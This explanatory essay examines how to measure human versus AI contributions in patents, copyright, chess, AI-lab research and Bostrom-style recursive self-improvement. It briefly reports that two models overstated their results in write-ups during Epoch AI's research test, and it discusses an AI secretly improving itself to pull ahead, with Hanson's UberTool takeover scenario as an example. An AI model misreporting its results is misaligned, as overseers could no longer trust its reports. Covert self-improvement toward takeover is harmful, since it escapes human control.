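US officials can't leave the question open, because they have to decide who may own an invention or a picture that someone made with AI. A proof is a poor test case, since patents exclude abstract ideas and copyright covers a text's wording but not its argument. Mondaq's *When AI Generates The Idea* gives a better one, in which an engineer asks an AI system how to charge a battery faster without producing more heat. The AI searches thousands of patents and papers, finds a relationship that others had overlooked and proposes a new design. The engineer sees that the design is valuable and tells her team to build it.

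In guidance issued in February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) tried to judge such cases by the Pannu factors, a test for deciding which of several people are joint inventors. Mondaq's *The Human Element* quotes the guidance, under which even someone working alone with an AI had "to make a significant contribution to the invention". But it is hard to say what would be significant next to the AI's contribution.

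The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* withdrew this approach on 28 November 2025. The USPTO now applies the Pannu factors only among people and no longer compares the engineer with the AI system, because an AI system is not a person and can't be a joint inventor. The engineer is the inventor if she conceived the invention, which means having a specific, settled idea of the solution, "not just a general goal or research plan". The idea has to be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could put it into practice without extensive research.

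The engineer had only a goal when she typed her question. The AI's answer gave her a complete idea of the design. The USPTO guidance treats AI systems as tools even when they "generate ideas", and points out that inventors have always been free to use other people's ideas and help. But it also defines conception as the formation of the idea in the inventor's mind, and it doesn't settle whether understanding a machine's proposal is enough. If it isn't, the design has no inventor. *When AI Generates The Idea* suggests that the engineer may still be the inventor, but Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026) warns businesses not to assume so when someone gives an AI a broad objective and adopts its solution.

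Joint inventorship requires a threshold contribution, not a particular share. According to Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026), co-inventors need not contribute equally, as long as each contributes significantly to at least one of the patent's claims. Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) advises companies to review each contribution, which it considers more useful than estimating a percentage of AI involvement. That seems right, because the percentage may have no correct value.

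A patent's list of human inventors is no evidence that people did most of the work. If AI agents ran every experiment and suggested most of the ideas behind a new chip, the patent could still name only the engineers who conceived the claimed design.

### Copyright: who chose the details

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture and listed a system called the "Creativity Machine" as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025), a federal appeals court rejected this in March 2025. The judge reasoned that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human, since, for example, it ties the length of copyright to the author's lifetime and provides for the author's widow and children. The ruling allows people to hold copyright in works they make with AI, but does not settle how much they have to contribute. The Supreme Court declined to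 hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) distinguishes AI that assists human creativity from AI that stands in for it. It concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. One reason is that identical prompts can produce many different outputs (quoted in HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI*, 2025).

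The Copyright Office holds the person's prompt fixed and looks at how much can still vary because of the machine. This resembles Douer and Meyer's method with the roles reversed, since they hold the machine's output fixed and look at the remaining variation due to the person.

How much of a result is due to the human depends on how finely we describe the result. One group of patent and copyright owners told the U.S. Copyright Office that someone who asks an image generator for a city under water will get a city under water. Universal Music Group compared the user to someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then claims to have co-written it. The user's prompt determines the subject, but the AI chooses details such as the shape of every window, and copyright protects choices at that level of detail. Three law professors argued that a prompt could therefore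 be enough for copyright if it specified enough of the details, and the Copyright Office accepts that future systems might give users that much control.

The Copyright Office does not accept effort alone as grounds for copyright. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office compared repeated prompting to the "sweat of the brow" argument, the idea that hard work earns copyright, which the Supreme Court has rejected. So the Office would not count the mathematician's working time, whether it was 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

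The artist Jason Allen is challenging this position in court. He used more than 600 prompts to make a picture that won first place at the Colorado State Fair, and the Copyright Office refused to register it (Brooks, 2026, *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*). Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects their pictures (Mondaq, 2026, *Copyrighting AI And Art*). The Copyright Office had already answered a similar comparison with Jackson Pollock, whose splashes of paint were partly random, by saying that a painter like Pollock still carries out the idea and is mainly responsible for the details. Allen's case was still pending on 25 November 2026 (Myers, 2026, *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*).

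Where possible, the Copyright Office avoids the problem by dividing a work into parts. Allen could have registered his own edits if he had given up any claim to the AI-generated parts. This works when the parts are separable, but it is harder to apply to a picture by Ankit Sahni, who took a photograph of a sunset and had an AI system redo it in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Sahni's photograph and choice of style show throughout the picture, but so does the AI's work. Like the mathematician's proof, the picture has no part that one can simply assign to the person. The Office refused to register it, and a company sued over the refusal on 8 May 2026.

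Patent and copyright law can also lead to opposite conclusions about a person's contribution. Someone who designs a device and has an AI write the description may be the inventor of the device but not the author of the text. If they swap tasks, the person is the author but may not be the inventor. Which contribution counts as the largest depends on which feature of the result matters, and for most forecasts about AI the idea matters more than the wording.

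### Comparisons that hold up

Shares are straightforward when contributions simply add together. If a program has 100 unrelated bugs and the AI fixes 80 while a programmer fixes 20, the split is 80–20 whether it is measured by what each does alone, by what the team would lose without each, or by the Shapley value. Working time might give a different split, which is a reason not to use it as the measure.

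When the two sides depend on each other, we can still put limits on the human share. Any reasonable way of dividing the joint gain gives the human side at least what it would produce alone, and at most what the team would lose without it. For the laboratory that produces 100 results a year, the human share is between 10 and 70 per cent, so the facts don't settle whether people or AI contribute more. If the researchers would instead produce 1 result alone and the agents 95, and together they still produced 100, the researchers' share would be between 1 and 5 per cent, and "mostly AI" would be correct however we divided the joint gain. For the mathematician's proof, the range is 0 to 100 per cent, so the facts don't favour any figure for her share.

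Bostrom's crossover, which depends on where improvement "mainly" comes from, is therefore well defined only when the whole range for the human share is above half or below it. A very small human share of the working hours doesn't ensure this. If the agents can't make any progress without the researchers' questions, the top of the range stays at 100 per cent, even if asking those questions takes five minutes a day.

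Changes are often easier to attribute than totals. If a company doubles its agents, keeps everything else the same and gets 30 per cent more results, the increase is due to the extra agents. If it also adds researchers, some of the increase may be due to the combination. When output is the product of two inputs and each grows by 1 per cent, output grows by 2.01 per cent, and only 0.01 percentage points of that come from the combination. When both inputs double, output rises by 300 per cent, with 100 percentage points from each input alone and 100 from the combination. Adding up many small changes can reduce this problem, but the totals may then depend on which input grew first. Attribution is likely to be hardest when both inputs are growing quickly.

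The most useful figures for forecasting are how much less the laboratory would produce without its researchers and how much less it would produce without its agents. These losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because they aren't shares of the output. Each estimate needs to state the period it covers and what, if anything, replaces the missing researchers or agents. Without researchers, the agents might work for a month on the questions they already have and then run out, but the laboratory could also hire other researchers. It could measure both losses by sending the researchers home for a while, switching off the agents for an equal period at another time, and counting the results from each period.

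## Measurements of the human share in joint work

Few companies would take their researchers off a project to measure how much they contribute. In chess, it is easy to compare results with and without human involvement, because people, programs and mixed teams can all play one another.

### Chess teams

In 1998 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match that let both players consult a chess program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with programs the two drew 3–3. Kasparov (2010) explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

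In 2005, people still made a large difference to mixed chess teams. Two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that year that allowed any combination of players and machines. Some opponents were grandmasters and some had faster hardware, but the amateurs were better at getting their programs to analyze the right positions deeply.

This advantage shrank as programs improved. *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (Kelly, 2014) reports that mixed teams won 53 games in a tournament that year and programs playing alone won 42. In 2017 a program without a human partner won a similar event. In correspondence chess, where players can consult programs for days over a single move, nearly all games between top players now end in draws.

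In 2005 the person in a mixed human-computer chess team clearly added something, but by 2017 too little to win a tournament. The person had the final say over every move in both years, so the human share of control stayed at 100 per cent while the human contribution fell towards zero. We can't assume that research will go the same way, because in chess everybody agrees on what counts as winning, and a program that already plays almost perfectly leaves a partner almost nothing to add.

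### People, AI and both together

Researchers have made the same three-way comparison for many other tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

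In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Removing the people would therefore have lowered the accuracy of the bird team by 17 percentage points and raised that of the review team by 4. A person can improve on the AI's answers only if she can tell which of them are wrong, and someone who judges reviews only slightly better than chance has little basis for doing so.

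Most of these experiments predate chatbots. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, and found that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The experiment did not test AI alone, so it shows how much people gained from using AI but not how much they contributed beyond what AI could do by itself. Most of the figures that AI laboratories publish about their own work also leave out this human contribution.

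### Lines of code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that went into production. Other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines, so people probably typed less than 20 per cent. But engineers also direct Claude and review its work, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

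Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800. If Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent of these, the other 160 lines would still exceed the 2024 total. Claude's share would have to pass 87.5 per cent before the rest fell below 100 lines. We therefore can't tell from the sharp fall in the human share of the code whether engineers write less code than they used to.

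Google's figures are similar. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25 per cent of the company's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent a year later and 75 per cent in 2026. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, counted whole changes as well as lines in an October 2026 safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the results in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but in September engineers delegated only 11.9 per cent of proposed changes entirely to agents, up from 7.5 per cent in April. The rest still needed work from a person, and a person checked every change before release.

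These two figures are compatible. If an agent writes 99 lines of a 100-line change and an engineer corrects the last one, the AI has written 99 per cent of the code, but the change still needed a person. The correction might have fixed a spelling mistake in a comment or prevented the program from deleting a month of results, and neither figure distinguishes these cases.

### Hours and interventions

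OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, including agents that run in parallel and agents that other agents start. Measured in hours, people did 1/4.1 of the work, or 24 per cent. Before June their share had been more than half.

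By October the figure had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May, according to the news site Infobae in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, that comes to about 8 agent-workdays for each human workday, or a human share of 11 per cent. It seems unlikely that researchers became half as important between August and October. Starting more agents is easy, and an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as many hours to the total as one that spends the night finding the answer.

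OpenAI's figures on interventions are more informative about whether agents need help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. In November OpenAI published a sequel, also called *Research acceleration*, with estimates of how often agents succeed without any help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
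|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates vary with the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

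OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. If they learned to keep the hardest four-hour tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise even with the same model. The number of interventions also doesn't measure how much they mattered. A researcher who spends ten seconds writing "use the newer dataset" may save the whole project. We also can't tell from a fall in interventions whether the agents have improved or the researchers have stopped checking them, and override rates have the same problem.

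Anthropic has published a broader estimate that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, according to Infobae. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. These answers are close to estimates of how much less the team would produce without its agents, but they are guesses about a hypothetical trade.

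### Who has the ideas

People might work a small share of the hours and still make most of the important choices. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced between January and August 2026. But a plan takes much less text than a program. If an agent recommends dropping one project in a single sentence and then writes 5,000 lines of code for another, almost none of its output counts as planning, even if that sentence determined what the team did for the next month.

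Asking researchers where their ideas came from avoids this problem. Infobae reports what OpenAI's staff said about two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the people who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) attributed all the central ideas to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but only began to work well after Codex suggested a modification. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

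These are recollections, and researchers may have an interest in remembering the ideas as their own. There is also no correct way to divide the modified idea between the human and the AI because, like the mathematician's proof, it needed contributions from both.

Anthropic tested research judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour while investigating a problem. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The suggestion from the best model of November 2025 was judged better in 51 per cent of cases, and that from the best model of April 2026 in 64 per cent.

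Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had turned out to be poor, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence of improvement, because every model was tested on the same moments.

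### Speed

None of these figures measures how much sooner results arrive because of AI. METR, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this with a randomised trial in early 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the programmers thought afterwards that AI had cut the time by 20 per cent.

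The trial tested tools that are now well out of date, on projects that the programmers had known for an average of five years. METR ran a second trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI seemed to shorten tasks by about 18 per cent for programmers from the first trial and 4 per cent for new recruits. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. Many programmers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the largest savings. Such trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

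The programmers' mistake about their own speed is a reason to be careful with staff surveys. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, could mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

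Kwa, a researcher at METR, instead uses the quantity of code, arguing that under standard economic assumptions, merging eight times as much code implies that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. Much depends on how useful the extra code is. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding now took no time, she could do only twice as much of the other work, so she would finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. If she writes eight times as much, a lot of it must be code she would not previously have thought worth writing.

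METR later examined the whole company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, with 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, that scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated very roughly that AI use accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

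AI's 80 per cent share of the acceleration amounts to about 38 per cent of current progress. If the old pace was 100 points a year, the new one is 190, and AI accounts for about 72 of the extra 90 points. Its true share of progress may be higher, because Anthropic's researchers were already getting some help from AI before the acceleration. People don't account for all of the remaining 62 per cent, since some of it comes from increases in computing power.

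The same employees who worked on these models estimated in informal polls that the newest one made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. If a researcher writes an analysis in one hour instead of twelve and then waits three days for an experiment to finish, the project barely speeds up.

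METR's own estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Benzinga (2026) reported a more cautious estimate from Anthropic, which thought in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR reviewed that report along with non-public data and concluded that it "overall understates" the acceleration.

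In October, Google DeepMind found no statistically significant speed-up in its own research. iXBT reports that DeepMind's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. Although that is 30 per cent faster, the data are consistent with no speed-up at all as well as with one large enough to matter. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

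AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and DeepMind, but one laboratory appears to have almost doubled its pace while the other can't yet detect a change. Part of the gap may come from the measurements, since METR included unreleased models and the two indexes differ. Even so, the share of code that AI writes seems a poor guide to how much a laboratory has sped up.

### Four human shares of one project

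Different measures of the human share could give very different figures for the same project. Suppose an engineer spends a day on a change to a training program, while her agents run for a total of 24.8 hours. The agents write 850 of the change's 1,000 lines, and she makes three of the four most important decisions. Without agents, the change would have taken her two days.

| Measure | What happened | Human share | Closest published figure for the human share |
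|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Agents wrote 850 of 1,000 lines | 15% | Under 20% (Anthropic, May 2026) |
| Hours | She worked for 8 hours, agents ran for 24.8 | 24% | 24% (OpenAI, August 2026) |
| Decisions | She made 3 of the 4 main ones | 75% | 74% of work not led by Claude (Infobae on Anthropic, August 2026) |
| Speed-up | The change took 1 day instead of 2 | 50% | At most about 62%, from METR's estimates for Anthropic, October 2026 |

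Measured by the speed-up, the human share is half, because she would have finished half of the change alone in the same day. As with the formal measures of contribution, this is different from the share she was needed for. If the agents could not have started without her decisions, she was needed for the whole change, because they would have finished none of it alone.

People can cite the lines of code AI writes to argue that AI already builds itself, or the decisions people make to argue that people remain central. The speed-up from AI is the most useful of the four metrics for forecasting how fast the laboratory will progress, but it is also the hardest to measure.

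### Research without human judgement

We can also leave people out of a project and see what the agents produce. Anthropic did this for the AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers compared the strong model's performance with the weak supervisor's help to a floor (the weak supervisor's own performance) and a ceiling (the strong model trained on correct answers). If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 70 would recover half the gap.

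Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent. In the example, these results correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4 points. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, using about $18,000 of computing.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, ten times as long as the two researchers combined if each researcher worked a 40-hour week. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had chosen the problem and how to score the answers, so the agents always had a number to improve. Claude also does very well on another test with a fixed goal, making the code that trains a small model run faster. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

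AI models can fall short of human researchers even when the goal is measurable. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI could have invented it.

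In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that humans had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Measured by working time or lines of code, the human share of these projects was close to zero. These measures are misleading here because the projects may have failed for lack of human judgement.

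These tests are small, and AI research agents have improved quickly. Together with Anthropic's safety project, the tests suggest that in mid-2026 agents could outperform people at searching for ways to improve a score, but were less reliable at inventing new methods and at judging whether they had succeeded. In Epoch AI's test, a laboratory that relied on the agents' own reports would have overestimated its progress.

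### Credit in mathematics

AI sometimes supplies the main ideas as well. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The method uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers' part was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

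This reverses the division of labour that OpenAI's researchers described for building GPT-6.2 Astra, where people supplied most of the ideas and AI helped carry them out. One possible reason is that mathematicians can check a proof by reading it, while an idea for training a model may need a large and expensive experiment. An AI system can therefore try many bad ideas in mathematics without running a large experiment for each one.

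A reader who looked only at the names of the paper's three human authors would badly misjudge the human share. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), the Leiden Declaration, signed by thousands of mathematicians, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The same proof could therefore appear under the names of three people, a company or a model. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI, but a disclosure can cover anything from the central idea to a polished introduction.

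How much credit the people deserve also depends on what mathematics is supposed to produce. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Khanna, Putterman and Song say they contributed little to producing a correct algorithm. But if the goal is an argument that other people can understand, they did a substantial part of the work by simplifying and clarifying it.

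## What counts as the self in recursive self-improvement

Whether a laboratory's AI is improving itself depends partly on what "itself" refers to. It could be one model, a company's whole series of models, or the company including its staff. Even a perfect measurement of who does what in the laboratory would therefore not settle the question.

### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence with one equation:

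rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If 100 units of effort a year go into a system and each point of improvement takes 20 units, the system gains 5 points a year. If the effort doubles but each point also takes twice as much effort, the system still gains 5 points a year.

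The system itself can supply some of the effort. Suppose people supply 80 of the 100 units and the AI supplies 20. If the AI becomes twice as capable and supplies 40, the total rises to 120, and progress speeds up by 20 per cent as long as recalcitrance stays the same. If the AI had supplied 80 units and people 20, the same doubling would have sped up progress by 80 per cent.

Bostrom's crossover is the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions, which in this example means more than 50 of the 100 units. Bostrom expects a strong feedback loop from then on, but nothing in the equation changes suddenly at the crossover. Doubling the AI's ability speeds up progress by 49 per cent if it supplies 49 units and by 51 per cent if it supplies 51.

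*Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), from researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, restates crossover as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster. Its employees spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching, or about 0.5 per cent of their working time, so they save about 0.05 per cent of it. Google then makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast as the last one. Even an instant search engine could save them no more than 0.5 per cent of their time.

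If Google also drove its employees' cars, arranged their meals and organised their thoughts, and made all these services 10 per cent more efficient, its employees might become nearly 10 per cent more productive. Grace would then say Google had reached the crossover, though she finds this hard to imagine. An AI company is a better candidate than a search company, because its engineers use its product for most of their coding.

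Grace doubts that crossover has to come soon after AI reaches human level. Bostrom expects AI at that level to attract more money and researchers, which would raise optimization power. Grace replies that many projects attract more effort without ever supplying as much of their own inputs as the rest of the world does. In her simple model, a project that starts at a tenth of the world's size and improves with the world's help doesn't reach crossover until it is as large as the world. The rest of the world also includes competing AI projects, which may be growing just as fast.

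### Three boundaries, two answers

Suppose 45 per cent of the inputs to a laboratory's next model come from AI, 25 per cent from the laboratory's staff, and 30 per cent from outside, as chips, electricity and published research. Whether the system has reached crossover depends on where we draw its boundary:

| System boundary | Share of inputs from inside | Past crossover? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 45% | No |
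| The laboratory, including its AI and staff | 70% | Yes |
| The whole economy | 100% | Yes, and it always was |

The term "the AI" is ambiguous. Suppose 15 of the 45 percentage points come from a competitor's coding model that the laboratory's engineers also use, and 10 of the 30 points from outside come from AI used by the chip makers. The laboratory's own models then supply only 30 per cent of the inputs, but all AI systems together supply 55 per cent. AI in general would be past crossover even though no particular AI was close to it.

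Widening the system's boundary can only raise the share of inputs that comes from inside, so anyone can claim a crossover by counting more of the world as part of the system. For the whole economy the claim is trivial, since no other economy could have supplied the inputs. Crossover is also neither necessary nor sufficient for rapid progress. The economy has been past crossover for its entire history without explosive growth. Bostrom rates organisations and networks as hard to improve, because people put vast effort into improving them and the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. A small laboratory, by contrast, could improve its models very quickly while taking nearly all its inputs from elsewhere.

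The percentages are also valid only if the inputs can be added up. When people and AI depend on each other, there may be no correct way to divide the result between them. The percentages also depend on the unit used to measure the inputs. If the laboratory spent four-fifths of its budget on computing power from other companies, most of its inputs measured by spending would come from outside, even if its own models had all the ideas.

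Purchases also make it harder to say what counts as the self. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* extends Bostrom's model to an AI that can either improve its own software or earn money to buy hardware. In the simplest version, where software and hardware matter equally, the AI gains intelligence fastest by putting half its effort into each. If software matters twice as much, the AI should put two-thirds of its effort into software.

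It is unclear whether the hardware counts as the AI's own output, since other companies made it but the AI's work paid for it. If it does count, then a bakery that buys its flour with the money from selling bread has already passed crossover too. If it doesn't, an AI that wrote all its own software and paid for all its own chips might still not have reached crossover.

Hoffman's model is useful for a different reason. It compares self-improvement with trade. If an AI can improve faster by trading than by working on itself, its progress stays tied to progress in the wider economy. If it has to make the best improvements itself and can keep them secret, it could pull far ahead of its rivals. This difference affects the outcome of a takeoff whether or not we call bought chips part of the self.

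### Tools that make better tools

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2008 that economies have always improved themselves, so it is not obvious why AI should be different. He was responding to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long public argument about fast takeoff. Hanson pointed out that toolmakers use tools, so better tools help people make still better ones. For example, a lathe can cut parts for a more precise lathe.

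Hanson imagined an investor reading a business plan from a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving each other. The company plans to sell very little at first, use its tools to improve its tools, and come out of hiding when it is ready to take over the world. A sensible investor would want very strong evidence. Tools sometimes improve each other in bursts, but these usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three such bursts in history had been large enough to change how fast the world economy grows.

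Engelbart's plan to use each set of tools to build the next was quite similar to recursive self-improvement in AI. His team produced the mouse and early forms of hypertext and shared-screen editing, but it did not pull ahead of everyone else. Other people took up the ideas, and the benefits spread slowly through the computer industry. Hanson argued that the usual case for an AI explosion would also have predicted one in Engelbart's laboratory.

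Yudkowsky replied that the human brain stayed fixed in all these loops. Engelbart's tools made it easier to edit a document and find it again, but his researchers still had to think of the next invention with the same brains. An AI that redesigns itself improves the system that does the inventing. Yudkowsky had argued similarly in the 1990s that if chip designers ran on their own chips, each doubling in chip speed would also double the designers' speed.

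Grace's figures for Google help explain why Engelbart's loop was weak. A tool that speeds up a small part of the work leaves the rest as slow as before, and in the 1960s the rest included nearly all the thinking.

However, writing, arithmetic and schooling changed what people could do with their brains, so it is not quite right to say that "the brain stayed fixed" through history. Engelbart would have counted these changes as gains in the intelligence of the whole system. The number of brains also grew, from about a billion in 1800 to more than eight billion now, partly because better tools produced more food. The economy therefore did improve the part of itself that invents things. AI differs from earlier tools in degree, but the degree is very large, because a company can start another copy of a model in minutes, while raising and training a new researcher takes more than twenty years.

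An AI laboratory in 2026 falls between Engelbart's and the one Yudkowsky had in mind. Its models write better code with each generation and have begun to contribute ideas, but the brains of the researchers who choose the direction have not improved. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed is so far consistent with both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. Hanson would expect a burst that levels off once the easy gains are gone, while Yudkowsky would expect each generation to add a further speed-up as long as the models keep taking over more of the inventing. A few more generations of models should provide much better evidence about who is right, wherever we draw the boundary of the self.

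In a later review of Bostrom's book, Hanson also doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. Better tools would not resolve this objection. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky said about brains and still expect many companies to improve together.

### Current definitions

When a model designs its successor, the series of models improves, but strictly speaking the model does not improve itself. Its own weights stay the same, and the company eventually stops running it. Similarly, a family business can do better under each generation without any of its owners becoming a better manager.

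*From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, avoids this difficulty by using "self" in a purely structural sense, so the AI that helps with the research need not be the AI that gets better. It predicts that the effect will be largest if AI research becomes fully automatic, but describes recursive improvement as taking many forms. One form, in which AI creates or selects better training data for the next generation, is plausibly happening already.

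Anthropic uses a much narrower definition in *When AI builds itself*, reserving "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It states that it has not reached this point. Anthropic also describes a future in which people still set research directions and judge results while AI does most of the rest. It thinks companies of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This would not count as recursive self-improvement under Anthropic's definition, so change could be very fast even if recursive self-improvement had not begun.

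In Anthropic's account of full recursive self-improvement, people also remain involved, moving most of their effort to oversight, validation and verification of a "virtual lab" that AI systems run. So "fully autonomous" describes the design work, which people can still check.

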